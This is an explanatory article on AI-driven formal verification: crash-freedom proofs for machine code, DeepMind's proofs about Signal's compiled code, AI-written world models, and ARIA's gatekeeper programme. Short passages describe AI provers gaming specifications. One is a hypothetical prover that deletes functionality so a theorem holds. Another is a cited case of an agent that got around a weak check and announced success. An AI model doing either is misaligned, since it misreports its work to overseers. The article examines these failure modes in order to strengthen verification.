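Theorem had used a similar idea in an earlier project, *lf-lean*. Its tool rocq-dove reads a piece of Rocq source code and generates a theorem that any valid translation into Lean must satisfy. It then grades AI-written translations and proofs against that theorem. In both projects, the specification comes from something that already exists, so the AI system cannot make its task easier by writing a weak one. This avoids a common problem in the vericoding benchmark, where language models had written or translated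 many of the specifications.

People also have less to review, since every program has the same definition of failure and an expert can check that definition once. The harnesses still need some review, because a harness that calls only one of a library's functions produces a theorem about only that function.

### When a proof gets stuck

The faulty `print_name` shows how an attempt at a proof can expose a bug:

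1. **Attempt the proof.** The agent has to show that every write stays inside the buffer. For the loop it uses an invariant, as in Dafny: i is at most n, and n is at most 16. Each pass runs only if i is less than n, so it writes to a place numbered 15 or lower.
2. **Get stuck.** The next line writes to place n, which is safe only if n is less than 16. The agent knows only that n is at most 16.
3. **Decide what is at fault.** The agent looks for an input that would make n equal 16. A 17-byte input that starts with 16 passes both of the function's checks, so the program is wrong.
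4. **Patch the bug.** The agent changes `n > 16` to `n > 15`.
5. **Continue.** It now knows that n is at most 15, so the write is safe, and it moves on to `puts`.

The third step is necessary because an agent can also get stuck on correct code. If the agent had left out of the loop invariant the fact that n stays unchanged, it would have stopped at the same line even after the patch. The right fix would then be to add that fact to the invariant rather than change the program.

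The kernel rejects a crash-freedom proof that doesn't cover every write. Any bug that violates the theorem within the model therefore blocks the proof until somebody fixes it, whereas a fuzzer can miss a bug by never trying the input that triggers it.

OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years. These discoveries are strong evidence that the proofs can catch bugs that fuzzing misses, since the libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz.

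A prover that is allowed to edit the program could make the theorem true by removing functionality. If the agent had changed `print_name` to return immediately, the theorem would be true and easy to prove, but the function would no longer print names. The library's ordinary tests and its maintainers have to catch a patch like that. The guarantee also applies only to the patched version, so it does not protect people who keep using the old one.

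Claude proved the 239 entry points but did not succeed with every target. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets Claude could not prove. The published proofs include those for targets that needed no code changes.

### 180 million lines of Rocq

OpenNET reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, an average of roughly 750,000 per entry point. The proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

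For comparison, verifying the small operating-system kernel seL4, one of the field's best-known achievements, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Claude's proofs have 900 times as many lines as seL4's, but the line count greatly exaggerates the difference in what they establish. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, which is much more than showing that it runs without crashing.

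Proofs about machine code are long partly because the compiler removes most of the structure that makes a program easy to follow. The loop in `print_name` has a variable called n in the C source, but in the compiled program n is a number in a processor register, and the proof may have to show at each instruction that nothing has overwritten it. The buffer is a range of memory addresses. If a bad write reaches a nearby location that holds the address the function should return to, the program may jump to the wrong instruction when the function ends.

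Nobody needs to read all this, since Rocq checks it. But each proof is about one specific file of machine code. A new version of the library, or even of the compiler, can move the code to different addresses and put n in a different register. Claude would then have to repair the proof or write another. Anthropic's Fermat proof needed many repairs when Lean and Mathlib changed, and software libraries also change often.

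Because the method works on machine code, developers do not have to rewrite old C code in a language designed for verification, which OpenNET considers the method's main benefit. Users also do not have to trust the compiler, because the proof fails if the compiler introduces a memory error that the C code did not contain.

### The processor and operating system as a world model

The model M describes a RISC-V processor and the parts of Linux that the programs use. RISC-V is an openly published set of processor instructions, simpler than the x86 instructions used by most laptops and servers.

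A model of this kind describes the machine's state, which consists of the contents of its registers and memory and the address of the next instruction. Each instruction has a rule that gives the next state. For example, the rule for addition is to add the values in two registers, discard anything that does not fit in 64 bits and store the result in a register. Another rule specifies what Linux may do when the program calls it, for example to read the next part of its input.

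This is a small world model in the sense used by Dalrymple and colleagues in their proposal for guaranteed safe AI. It predicts the effects of the program's actions, and the theorem is only as reliable as these predictions. For example, bugs like the one kirancodes found in Lean's runtime depend on a sum wrapping around. If the model's rule for addition had left out this wraparound, Claude could have proved that such a bug was impossible, and the kernel would have accepted the proof.

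A processor is one of the easiest parts of the world to model because it is built to follow a written manual. RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, publishes an official formal model, and engineers can compare a model with a chip by running the same instructions on both. Linux is harder to model because it is much larger and has no complete formal specification. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing trusted components that were not previously public and has invited others to verify its work. Those components are a good place for reviewers to start, because Rocq's kernel has already checked the proofs.

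The model also simplifies the conditions under which people use these libraries:

| In the proofs | In ordinary use |
|---|---|
| RISC-V processor | Usually x86 or ARM |
| Library code built into one file with musl, a small C library | Usually loaded at run time with glibc, a larger C library |
| One thread | Often several |
| Fixed amount of memory | Varies |
| Input under 64 MB through the chosen entry points | Any input the application allows, through any function |

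A bug in the library's C code is often present on every kind of processor, so fixing it for RISC-V helps other users too. But the theorem does not cover other compilers, which may introduce new errors, or multithreaded programs, where threads can change the same memory in ways that never happen in a single-threaded model.

OpenNET lists abnormal hardware behaviour as another omission. In a Rowhammer attack, for instance, a program reads parts of a memory chip so often that nearby bits flip. A proof cannot rule this out if its model assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it.

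### Zellic's proof for x86

Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic published a proof for x86, the kind of processor that most people use. Zellic and its partner V12 had started in mid-September, using frontier AI models guided by human experts to build a model of x86 programs on Linux in Lean (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Leip believes theirs is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a complete run of an x86 program with glibc built in.

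Both x86 and glibc make the work harder. The string comparison function in musl has 14 instructions on RISC-V, four of which are branches. The glibc version for the processor Zellic chose is highly optimised, with 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The startup code calls this function, so Zellic had to reason about it even for very simple programs. Glibc on x86 also runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V before a typical C program reaches its own first line.

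Zellic's theorem is narrower in some ways. It guarantees that every run that reaches the program's main function will end in a specified way. A run may still crash or get stuck during startup, although the theorem limits what it can do before that happens, including what it can print. The proof assumes that the program runs on the exact processor of Zellic's test machine, that Linux never refuses certain memory requests, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. Like Anthropic's proofs, it covers a single thread and code built into one file. Anthropic and Theorem showed that the method can work for many programs, and Zellic's proof shows it can also work in a more realistic setting.

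Leip argues that people can check the model once and reuse it for every program, so the checking effort per proof falls with each new proof. A mistake in the model would carry over to every proof.

### Programs that run correctly but give the wrong answer

If `print_name` printed every name backwards, it would still satisfy the crash-freedom theorem. This is a logic bug, behaviour that breaks the rules a program is supposed to follow. Developers often leave those rules unstated. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. It compares four ways of using language models to look for these bugs and finds that the simplest worked best. Searching this way cannot prove that a program has no logic bugs left.

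Crash-freedom is useful because it needs no description of what a particular program is for. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* gives a sense of how much easier this makes verification. The Autoharness tool generated 16,748 proof harnesses for the library, and the Kani verifier confirmed that 11,970 of them, about 71%, were free of the kinds of undefined behaviour it can check. Undefined behaviour means an operation, such as reading outside a buffer, after which the language guarantees nothing. Only 989 functions had proofs that they met a formal contract, and someone has to decide what each contract should require. Those proofs are about the source code, so they rely on the compiler being correct.

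Anthropic's project went beyond crash-freedom in two cases where a fuller description was available. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. This closes the loophole in lean-zip's main theorem, because a zlib file has a two-byte header and a checksum, so ordinary data copied unchanged would not normally meet the standard. However, RFC 1950 is written in English, so the result also depends on translating it accurately into formal logic.

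The second case was an interpreter that runs programs written in a subset of Python. Claude wrote it in Rust and used Verus to prove that it behaves like CPython, the standard version of Python. Verus can only compare the interpreter with a formal description of CPython's behaviour, so a valid proof doesn't rule out errors in that description.

The researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both the interpreter and CPython. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 programs that gave different results were all known edge cases, according to OpenNET. This is good evidence that the description is accurate for the kinds of program tested. Like fuzzing, though, the test covered only a sample of the possible programs.

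## Verifying Signal's cryptographic code

A messaging program could satisfy a crash-freedom theorem like those Claude proved and still send every message unencrypted. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs about what an attacker can learn from encrypted messages, covering compiled code from libsignal, the library behind Signal. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) call these the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

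The system, also called AlphaProof Code, is named after the olympiad prover AlphaProof. Its agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean in four weeks. The online summary of the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower figure of over three million.

### How Signal protects a conversation

Two phones first have to agree on a key that stays secret even if an attacker records everything they send. The classic method is Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. Alice picks the secret number 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. Bob does the same with his secret number, 15, and sends 19. Alice then raises 19 to the power 6, and Bob raises 8 to the power 15. When they divide their results by 23, both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret.

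An eavesdropper who sees 8 and 19 has to work out one of the secret numbers. This is easy with numbers so small, but nobody knows a practical way to do it for the elliptic curves Signal uses without a large quantum computer. In case someone builds one, Signal's handshake, PQXDH, mixes in a second secret from a method designed to resist quantum computers.

After the handshake, a mechanism called the Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys. One part of it works roughly like this:

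```rust
fn step(chain: Key) -> (Key, Key) {
    let message_key = hmac(chain, 1);  // encrypts one message
    let next_chain  = hmac(chain, 2);  // replaces the old chain key
    (message_key, next_chain)
}
```

The function `hmac` scrambles its inputs in a way that nobody knows how to reverse, and the phones delete old keys. A thief who steals the current chain key therefore cannot work back to the keys for earlier messages, a property called forward secrecy. The phones also regularly mix in fresh secrets, which can lock the thief out of later messages (post-compromise security).

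If a programmer typed `1` on both lines by mistake, the message key and the next chain key would be identical. Both phones would compute the same keys, so messages would still decrypt normally. But anyone who stole the new chain key could read the message just sent.

### A specification with an attacker in it

The main theorem about lean-zip relates a program's output to its input. Secrecy is harder to specify because it depends on what somebody else can work out. Cryptographers usually define it through a game, which in simplified form goes as follows:

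1. Alice and Bob run the protocol. The attacker controls the network and can read, delay, delete or replace their messages.
2. The attacker may steal keys from either phone at chosen moments.
3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length. Alice encrypts one of them, chosen by a coin flip.
4. The attacker guesses which one it was. The guess does not count if the stolen keys were ones that decrypt the message by design.

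The attacker's advantage measures how much better than chance the guesses are:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(A)=\left|\Pr[A\text{ guesses correctly}]-\tfrac12\right|$$

The protocol keeps messages confidential if this advantage is negligible for every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power.

Without the exception in step 4, no protocol could pass, because an attacker could steal the right key. But if the exception covered every attack that involved a stolen key, the program with the repeated `1` could pass too. Forward secrecy requires the attacker's guess to count when the theft happens after the phones have deleted the old keys.

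To prove such a theorem, cryptographers show how to turn any successful attack on the protocol into a method for solving a problem believed to be hard, such as finding Alice and Bob's shared secret from their public values, which are 8 and 19 in the example but much larger in practice. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, so the theorem shows only that breaking the protocol would require solving one of them or breaking another building block.

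Chaudhuri and colleagues call proofs in this style computational. Their proofs cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security against attackers with ordinary computers, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The team has only a symbolic proof that the handshake stays secret against a future attacker with a quantum computer.

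A symbolic proof assumes that encryption cannot be broken without the key, and it limits the attacker to a fixed list of moves, such as decrypting a message with a key they already have. This makes the proof simpler, but it cannot reveal a weakness in the mathematics of the encryption and does not bound the attacker's probability of success. The proof of protection against quantum computers therefore covers less of the protocol and relies on a cruder model of the attacker.

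### From the protocol to 140,000 instructions

Cryptographers had already proved properties of Signal's design. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues published such an analysis in 2016, as Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) notes. A proof about the design does not show that the code follows it. Shipped code "rarely looks like the clean algorithm in a standard" because developers optimise it heavily for particular processors, according to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*.

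The chain-key step shows how the levels fit together:

| Level | The chain-key step at that level |
|---|---|
| Security property | Stealing the new chain key does not reveal the message just sent |
| Protocol | The message key is HMAC(chain, 1) and the next chain key is HMAC(chain, 2) |
| Program | The Rust function `step` |
| Machine code | Instructions that load the old key, run the HMAC code twice and store the results |

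The security proof connects the first two levels. A second proof has to show that the machine code does what the protocol prescribes. For this step, whenever the instructions finish, the right bytes of memory must hold HMAC(chain, 1) and HMAC(chain, 2). The program must also send only what the protocol allows. If both proofs hold, anyone who could break the compiled program could also break the protocol, which the security proof rules out under its assumptions. The second proof would fail for the program with the repeated `1`, because memory would hold the wrong value.

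The team compiled version 0.105.4 of libsignal with the standard Rust compiler for 64-bit ARM Linux and reasoned about the resulting file, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. The Rust source therefore does not need its own proof. As with Anthropic's proofs, users have to trust a mathematical model of the processor but not the compiler.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* that the verified code takes up about 560 KB, or 140,000 instructions. The proof therefore has about 46 lines per instruction. One of Claude's crash-freedom proofs needed 33 lines per instruction to establish much less, although lines of Lean and Rocq are only roughly comparable.

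Researchers had also verified protocols at the machine-code level before. Nasrabadi (2025) presents CryptoBap, a framework that does this for ARM and RISC-V processors. AlphaProof Code adds a proof for a large, widely used library whose developers did not write it with verification in mind.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the cryptographic building blocks are sound. They also cannot protect against an attacker who intercepts the first exchange and gives Alice and Bob false identity keys, so that each sets up a secure conversation with the attacker. Symbolic Software (2026) modelled this attack on Signal with its tool Verifpal, and all six security properties it tested failed. Signal added automatic key checks in August, but AlphaProof Code did not test how they work in the finished app, according to Antipov.

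The proofs also leave out key generation, so they assume good random numbers. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a case in which this assumption failed in Debian, a version of Linux. A faulty change to the cryptographic library OpenSSL left so little randomness that attackers could guess the keys. A proof about how the phones use their keys would still have been valid with those keys.

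A third gap is side channels, which leak information through something other than the program's output, such as timing or power use. Suppose a phone checks a 16-byte authentication code one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. A forger who can measure the delay learns how many bytes were right, and can find the whole code in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts instead of 2¹²⁸. The program gives the correct answer every time, so a model without timing would not reveal the problem.

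The usual defence is to write code whose running time does not depend on secrets. This property can also be stated as a theorem. In simplified form, two runs that differ only in their secrets must execute the same instructions and use the same memory addresses. Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues develop a logic for comparing such runs of machine code in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*. Nasrabadi's work also covers leaks caused by the processor's internal design. Future proofs about Signal could therefore cover some side channels, though they would need a more detailed processor model.

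The team verified a small command-line tool, linked to libsignal, that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. The work did not cover group chats, accounts on several devices or the Android and iPhone apps. The researchers expect the results to apply to the apps if those run the protocol code unchanged. WhatsApp uses a version of the same protocol, but Antipov cites an independent 2026 study that found differences between libsignal and WhatsApp Web.

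Some real attacks do not involve the cryptography. Antipov gives the example of an attacker who links an extra device to someone's account and then receives their messages. Most users would want "nobody else can read my messages" to cover this attack, but the theorems do not cover it.

### Who wrote and checked the specifications

Five specialists directed the project. They decided what security properties the code should have and approved the formal versions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 helped write these versions in Lean, and people reviewed every one. Teams of Gemini agents then wrote the proofs without step-by-step guidance. AlphaProof Code accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

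The agents also audited the finished work and flagged about 1% of it for people to recheck. A reader of Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026) asked who would read six million lines of Lean. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, so people need to review only about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and the model of the ARM processor.

That is still a lot to get right, more than four times the number of crucial lines behind the statement of the classification of finite simple groups. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified, reports a key derivation that passed every proof obligation even though its parts were transposed. It also reports that an agent got around a weak check and announced success.

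To test their specifications, Chaudhuri and colleagues reintroduced two old Signal bugs into a separate copy of the code. One made the program save an insecure session state, and the other interfered with the check on a public key when two phones reconnected. In both cases, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version violated a security theorem. Such a proof is much better evidence than a failed proof attempt. It shows that the specifications are strong enough to exclude these two bugs, though the team chose bugs it already knew about.

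The project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it covered. According to Antipov, it did find 15 gaps and errors in earlier academic work on the Double Ratchet, which the Triple Ratchet builds on. None was a fault in Signal's current code.

*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that Signal's staff gave feedback on the method. Ehren Kret, Signal's head of technology, said the proofs had made Signal more confident in its code. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer not involved in the project, wrote that it "seems like a good thing" but did not assess the specifications. Neither comment is a detailed review of the 26,000 trusted lines. Google DeepMind has published these lines with the proofs, so other cryptographers can check them.

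Signal Shot, a separate public project with funding from Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation, aims to verify Signal's software in Lean. It starts with its own models of the protocol and the attacker. Proving its definitions equivalent to Google DeepMind's would be a useful check on both.

### Why cryptography is a favourable case

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes CryptoProver, an AI system that verified curve25519-dalek, a library Signal uses, in 11.4 hours for $467. An earlier effort took three people five months, but CryptoProver started with the high-level contracts and a library of trusted facts already written. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote 125,000 lines of proof about cryptographic code in Rust, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of code.

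These projects benefit from decades of work on defining security. In the early 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined secure encryption in terms of what an attacker can learn, and Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an attacker who controls the network but can use only a fixed set of operations. Modern computational and symbolic proofs build on these ideas. Signal also publishes detailed descriptions of its protocols, which the specialists and their AI models could start from.

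The security definitions improved partly because each new attack gave cryptographers a reason to check whether their definitions ruled it out. Early definitions covered attackers who only eavesdropped. Cryptographers later added attackers who send altered messages and watch the response, and in 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to use this kind of attack against web servers.

Scaling up remains difficult even with good definitions. Google told *Wired* that the method needs a lot of computing power, but has not disclosed the cost. Chaudhuri said there is "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software.

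### What would replace the security game

The requirement "this AI system causes no serious harm" has no comparable definition. In the security game, the attacker wins by correctly guessing a coin flip, which a computer can check. For the AI system, somebody would have to write a formula for serious harm. Because harm happens to people, often long after the system produces its output, the formula would also need a model connecting the output to the harm.

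The attacker is also harder to describe for an AI system than for Signal. Signal's attacker can do anything to messages on the network but lacks certain keys, and without them would have to do a calculation for which mathematicians have found no practical method. An AI system may face users who lie to it, or may itself be the attacker. No known mathematical problem limits how well a capable system can persuade somebody to do something dangerous.

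Developers can still use the cryptographers' method to prove narrower properties. Suppose an AI medical assistant holds one of two patients' files, and an outsider who sees everything it sends has to guess whose file it is. A developer could try to prove that the outsider does almost no better than chance, perhaps by proving that the software around the assistant blocks any output that depends on the file. Such a proof would guarantee privacy without requiring an explanation of how the AI model works.

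The same assistant could still recommend a fatal dose. To rule that out, the specification would have to define which doses are dangerous for which patients, and the formal model would have to include the drug, the patient's body and whoever acts on the advice. Doctors could write down some of this, but if they missed a drug interaction, the theorem would still be true even though the patient was at risk. Cryptographers found many of the gaps in their definitions by attacking schemes on paper or in a laboratory. Developers could test some definitions of harm in simulations, but a simulation reveals only the harms that its model includes.

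## World models written by AI

Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI systems to write most of the world models that guaranteed safe AI requires. Most of the AI-written models that researchers have so far compared with the systems they describe are models of software, games or simulated robots.

### Models of existing code

In 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write formal models of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. Claude used Lean and sometimes TLA+, a language for describing how a system can move from one state to the next. A program called a model checker explores the states a TLA+ model can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs. Some of the bugs were race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

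*An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) describes a similar success with etcd, a distributed database. A tool running Claude Sonnet 4.5 received recorded runs of a small etcd program but no rules to check. It wrote a TLA+ model, chose a safety rule and found a sequence of steps that broke it. The sequence matches a then-unfixed bug reported in April 2026, after Sonnet's training data ended.

A model can be partly wrong and still find bugs, because a programmer can try each suspicious sequence on the real program and discard the false alarms. A proof that no bug exists can't be checked this way, because it gives the programmer no sequence to try. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this objection in *The proof is in the spec*, written for the company Runtime Verification. They accept that Cherny's bugs are real but argue that a proof about Claude's model applies to the program only where the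 model matches it. If Claude leaves the code that handles an error out of the model, the proof can succeed without covering that code.

SysMoBench, a benchmark of 11 systems, measures how often AI-written TLA+ models match the systems' code. Its developers had asked Claude to model etcd's version of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a database consistent. According to SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+*, Claude essentially reproduced the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper, and that model had little to do with etcd's code. The benchmark therefore compares each model with recorded changes of state in the real system. Leading language models scored nearly 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on agreement with the code and 41% on whether their TLA+ models had the required properties.

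Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, shows what goes wrong. The servers elect a leader by exchanging votes. In simplified Python, the difference is:

```python
# ZooKeeper: a new vote replaces the sender's old one
votes[sender] = vote

# Claude's model: the old vote stays
votes = votes | {(sender, vote)}
```

If a server votes for A and then switches to B, Claude's model keeps both votes, so A could win with support it no longer has. The model also blocks every message from a later election round. In every election, the real program receives such messages, updates its own round number and then handles them. A proof about Claude's model would not cover the states the program reaches after that.

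Agents that can read a whole codebase do much better. Specula, an agent from the same team, gets full marks for agreement and properties on the current tasks. However, the comparison covers only recorded behaviour. In one run, the recordings of a lock never included one of its actions, so the benchmark could not test that part of the model. People also do some of the modelling in the benchmark's simplest set-up. *Review SysMoBench* points out that the instructions there list which actions to include and which to skip.

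Other mistakes make a proof easier. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI system had to formalise a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) It wrote:

```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

Assuming that 3ˣ = 5 for some natural number x makes any claim provable, even a false one, because no such x exists. An impossible assumption in a world model would likewise let an AI system prove any safety certificate. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, although only 60.5% were faithful.

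For software, programmers can use a second proof to show that the code matches the model. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a model of a blockchain's balance checks. The company later proved that the model is equivalent to the C++ function that performs the checks. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code with a program that follows a formal definition of the language, because fixing one faulty rule then corrects every translation. An easier check is to run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results, though this can miss differences. Anthropic's crash-freedom proofs started from the machine code itself, so they required models of only the processor and operating system.

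### Simulators written as programs

To predict what an AI system's actions will do outside a computer, somebody needs a simulator. Many recent experiments ask a language model to write one as an ordinary program, called a code world model. This invented example describes a robot on a track:

```python
def step(position, battery, action):
    if action == "right" and battery > 0:
        return position + 1, battery - 1
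    return position, battery
```

A planner can call `step` repeatedly to compare plans before the robot moves. People can read the program and correct it, which they cannot easily do with a neural network that has learned the same behaviour from video.

An early system, WorldCoder, wrote one Python program to describe everything in its environment. It needed little data but struggled beyond simple gridworlds, according to *PoE-World* (2025). *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a 2024 system by Dainese and colleagues in which a language model edits a program and a search keeps the versions that best explain recorded transitions. Lehrach and colleagues extended the approach to board games in 2025. Their language model turned written rules and sample games into a simulator, which a standard search algorithm used to choose moves. This worked better than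 asking the language model for moves directly.

PoE-World combines many small programs, each of which predicts one aspect of the environment, by multiplying their probabilities:

$$p(\text{next state})\propto\prod_i p_i(\text{next state})$$

Suppose one program gives a 90% chance that an object moves and a 10% chance that it stays, while another gives 50% to each. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.45 and 0.05, which rescale to 90% and 10%. A program with no useful information therefore doesn't change the prediction, so each program can specialise. PoE-World used a brief demonstration to build models good enough for planning in complex Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge.

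*VisualPatchWorld* (2026) separates the form of a physical law from its constants. A language model proposes several kinds of program, such as one with friction and one without. An optimiser fits each program's constants to the same recordings, and the system keeps the program that best predicts several steps of held-out data. The system can still select a wrong law if the language model never proposed the right one.

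*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) measures how much an accurate program helps in a small 12-step simulated task. The AI-written program reproduced the environment exactly.

| How the agent chose its actions | Score | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| Looking three steps ahead with the AI-written program | 7.5 | 0.03 seconds |
| Looking three steps ahead with the true environment | 7.5 | Under 0.01 seconds |
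| Looking two steps ahead with a language model's predictions | 0.0 | 86 seconds |
| Following a simple rule | 5.0 | Under 0.01 seconds |
| Acting at random | 3.8 | – |

The language model's score of zero is partly due to replies that the planner could not parse, and the planner searched only two steps ahead. Even so, planning with a bad model gave worse results than not planning.

The most practical results come from robotics. In *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026), an agent using the small model Qwen3.8-Flash writes a simulator of its task before it writes the robot's program. Its success rate was 89.4% across 80 simulated tasks from the LIBERO-Pro benchmark. The agent also predicts the result of each subgoal so that the robot can detect a failure and recover. Because these predictions may be wrong, the researchers introduce faults during development, and only predictions that detect them may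 interrupt the robot's program.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) shows that a simulator can accurately predict the results of random moves and still not be good enough to play with, because random play rarely reaches some important rules. Suppose a rule applies to one random move in 10,000. A test on 1,000 random moves has about a 90% chance of missing it, but an opponent who knows the rule can use it in every game.

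These experiments measured how well programs performed on tests, which does not bound their errors elsewhere. The program in the 12-step task was exact, but it was copying software, which has source code to compare with, and a hospital does not.

### How small errors add up

A certificate about a real system needs a bound on the model's error as well as a proof. Let P give the real probability of every possible history, meaning everything that happens while the system runs, and let Q give the probabilities in the model. Define the distance d(P, Q) as the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Since harm is one such event,

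$$P(\text{harm})\le Q(\text{harm})+d(P,Q)$$

The proof bounds only Q(harm), the probability of harm in the model. If that bound is 1% and the distance between the model and reality is 5%, the real probability could be as high as 6%.

The distance grows with time. If the model's probabilities for the next step are always within δ of the real ones, whatever has happened so far, then after n steps

$$d(P,Q)\le n\delta$$

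With δ = 0.0001, the error allowance is 1% after 100 steps and 100% after 10,000, when the bound becomes meaningless because no probability can exceed 100%. A controller that acts ten times a second would take 10,000 steps in under 17 minutes. The slightly sharper formula that Dalrymple and colleagues use, (1 − ε)ⁿ, gives an allowance of 63% at that point, which is hardly more useful. To keep the allowance at 1% for a year at the same rate, δ would have to be about three in 100 billion.

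This bound is a worst case. Many errors do no harm, and some cancel out, so the real system may be much safer. But a certificate can't include that extra safety unless someone has established it.

Testing alone is a slow way to establish even a modest δ. For a deterministic system, about 30,000 independent, error-free tests are needed for 95% confidence that the model is wrong in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. That result applies only to situations like the ones tested. A capable AI system might steer towards unusual states where the model is wrong, because plans that would fail in reality can look excellent in the model.

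### Models that allow more than reality

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, sets out a remedy in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The model does not have to predict exactly what will happen. It can allow a range of behaviour, as long as the range includes the truth. Engineers call this a sound overapproximation. If 𝓜 is the set of possibilities the model allows and P is among them, then

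$$P(\text{harm})\le\max_{Q\in\mathcal M}Q(\text{harm})$$

The error term has gone, and the number of steps no longer matters.

If a model assumes that a car's brakes slow it by exactly 6 metres per second every second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 33 metres to stop. If the model instead allows any value from 4 to 8, the car must leave 50 metres, and a proof that this distance is enough holds for every value in the range.

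Allowing for a wider range of conditions makes the car more cautious. On ice, the brakes might slow it at only 1 m/s², and the stopping distance would be 200 metres. A model that leaves out ice gives no guarantee in winter, but one that always allows for ice makes the car leave 200 metres in summer too, unless its sensors can rule ice out. Someone also still has to show that real conditions fall within the model's range, which no proof inside the model can do.

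The same remedy works for software. For example, a model of ZooKeeper could let a server either keep or replace an old vote. A proof covering both possibilities would also apply to the real program, though the model checker might report failures that could never happen in the real program.

Ammann also recommends the original proposal's monitor, which can switch to a simpler backup. The proofs then only have to show that the main controller stays in states from which the backup can recover, so each proof can cover just the next few steps. The small chances of a missed error still add up over a long run, and the monitor must detect a problem while there is time to act.

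Her example of a good simplified model is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot. Its developers trained it in a simulation that was fitted to data and represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot could beat most people, but nobody had certified how large the simulation's errors could be. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, doubts that useful overapproximations are feasible for the systems that matter. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

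### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep another AI system within agreed limits. AI and human experts would write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and teams of people would audit it. Other AI systems would prove bounds on the probability of harm and train controllers that were easy to verify. By the end of the programme, ARIA hoped to show a system that outperformed existing operations in at least one area, such as balancing an electricity grid, where deploying it fully would be worth billions of pounds.

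The plan has changed considerably:

| Part | Original plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language and platform for models, specifications and proofs | ARIA has widened the scope and is still building the toolkit |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one organisation to develop the AI methods | ARIA cancelled the award and moved the money to tools |
| Applications | Controllers for physical systems such as grids and supply chains | ARIA dropped the second funding round and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects |

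ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives Dalrymple's reason for the first change. General-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon gain many of the necessary abilities without a specialised team. He would probably have rejected every applicant for the £18 million. Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, gives a second reason in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). An early international agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

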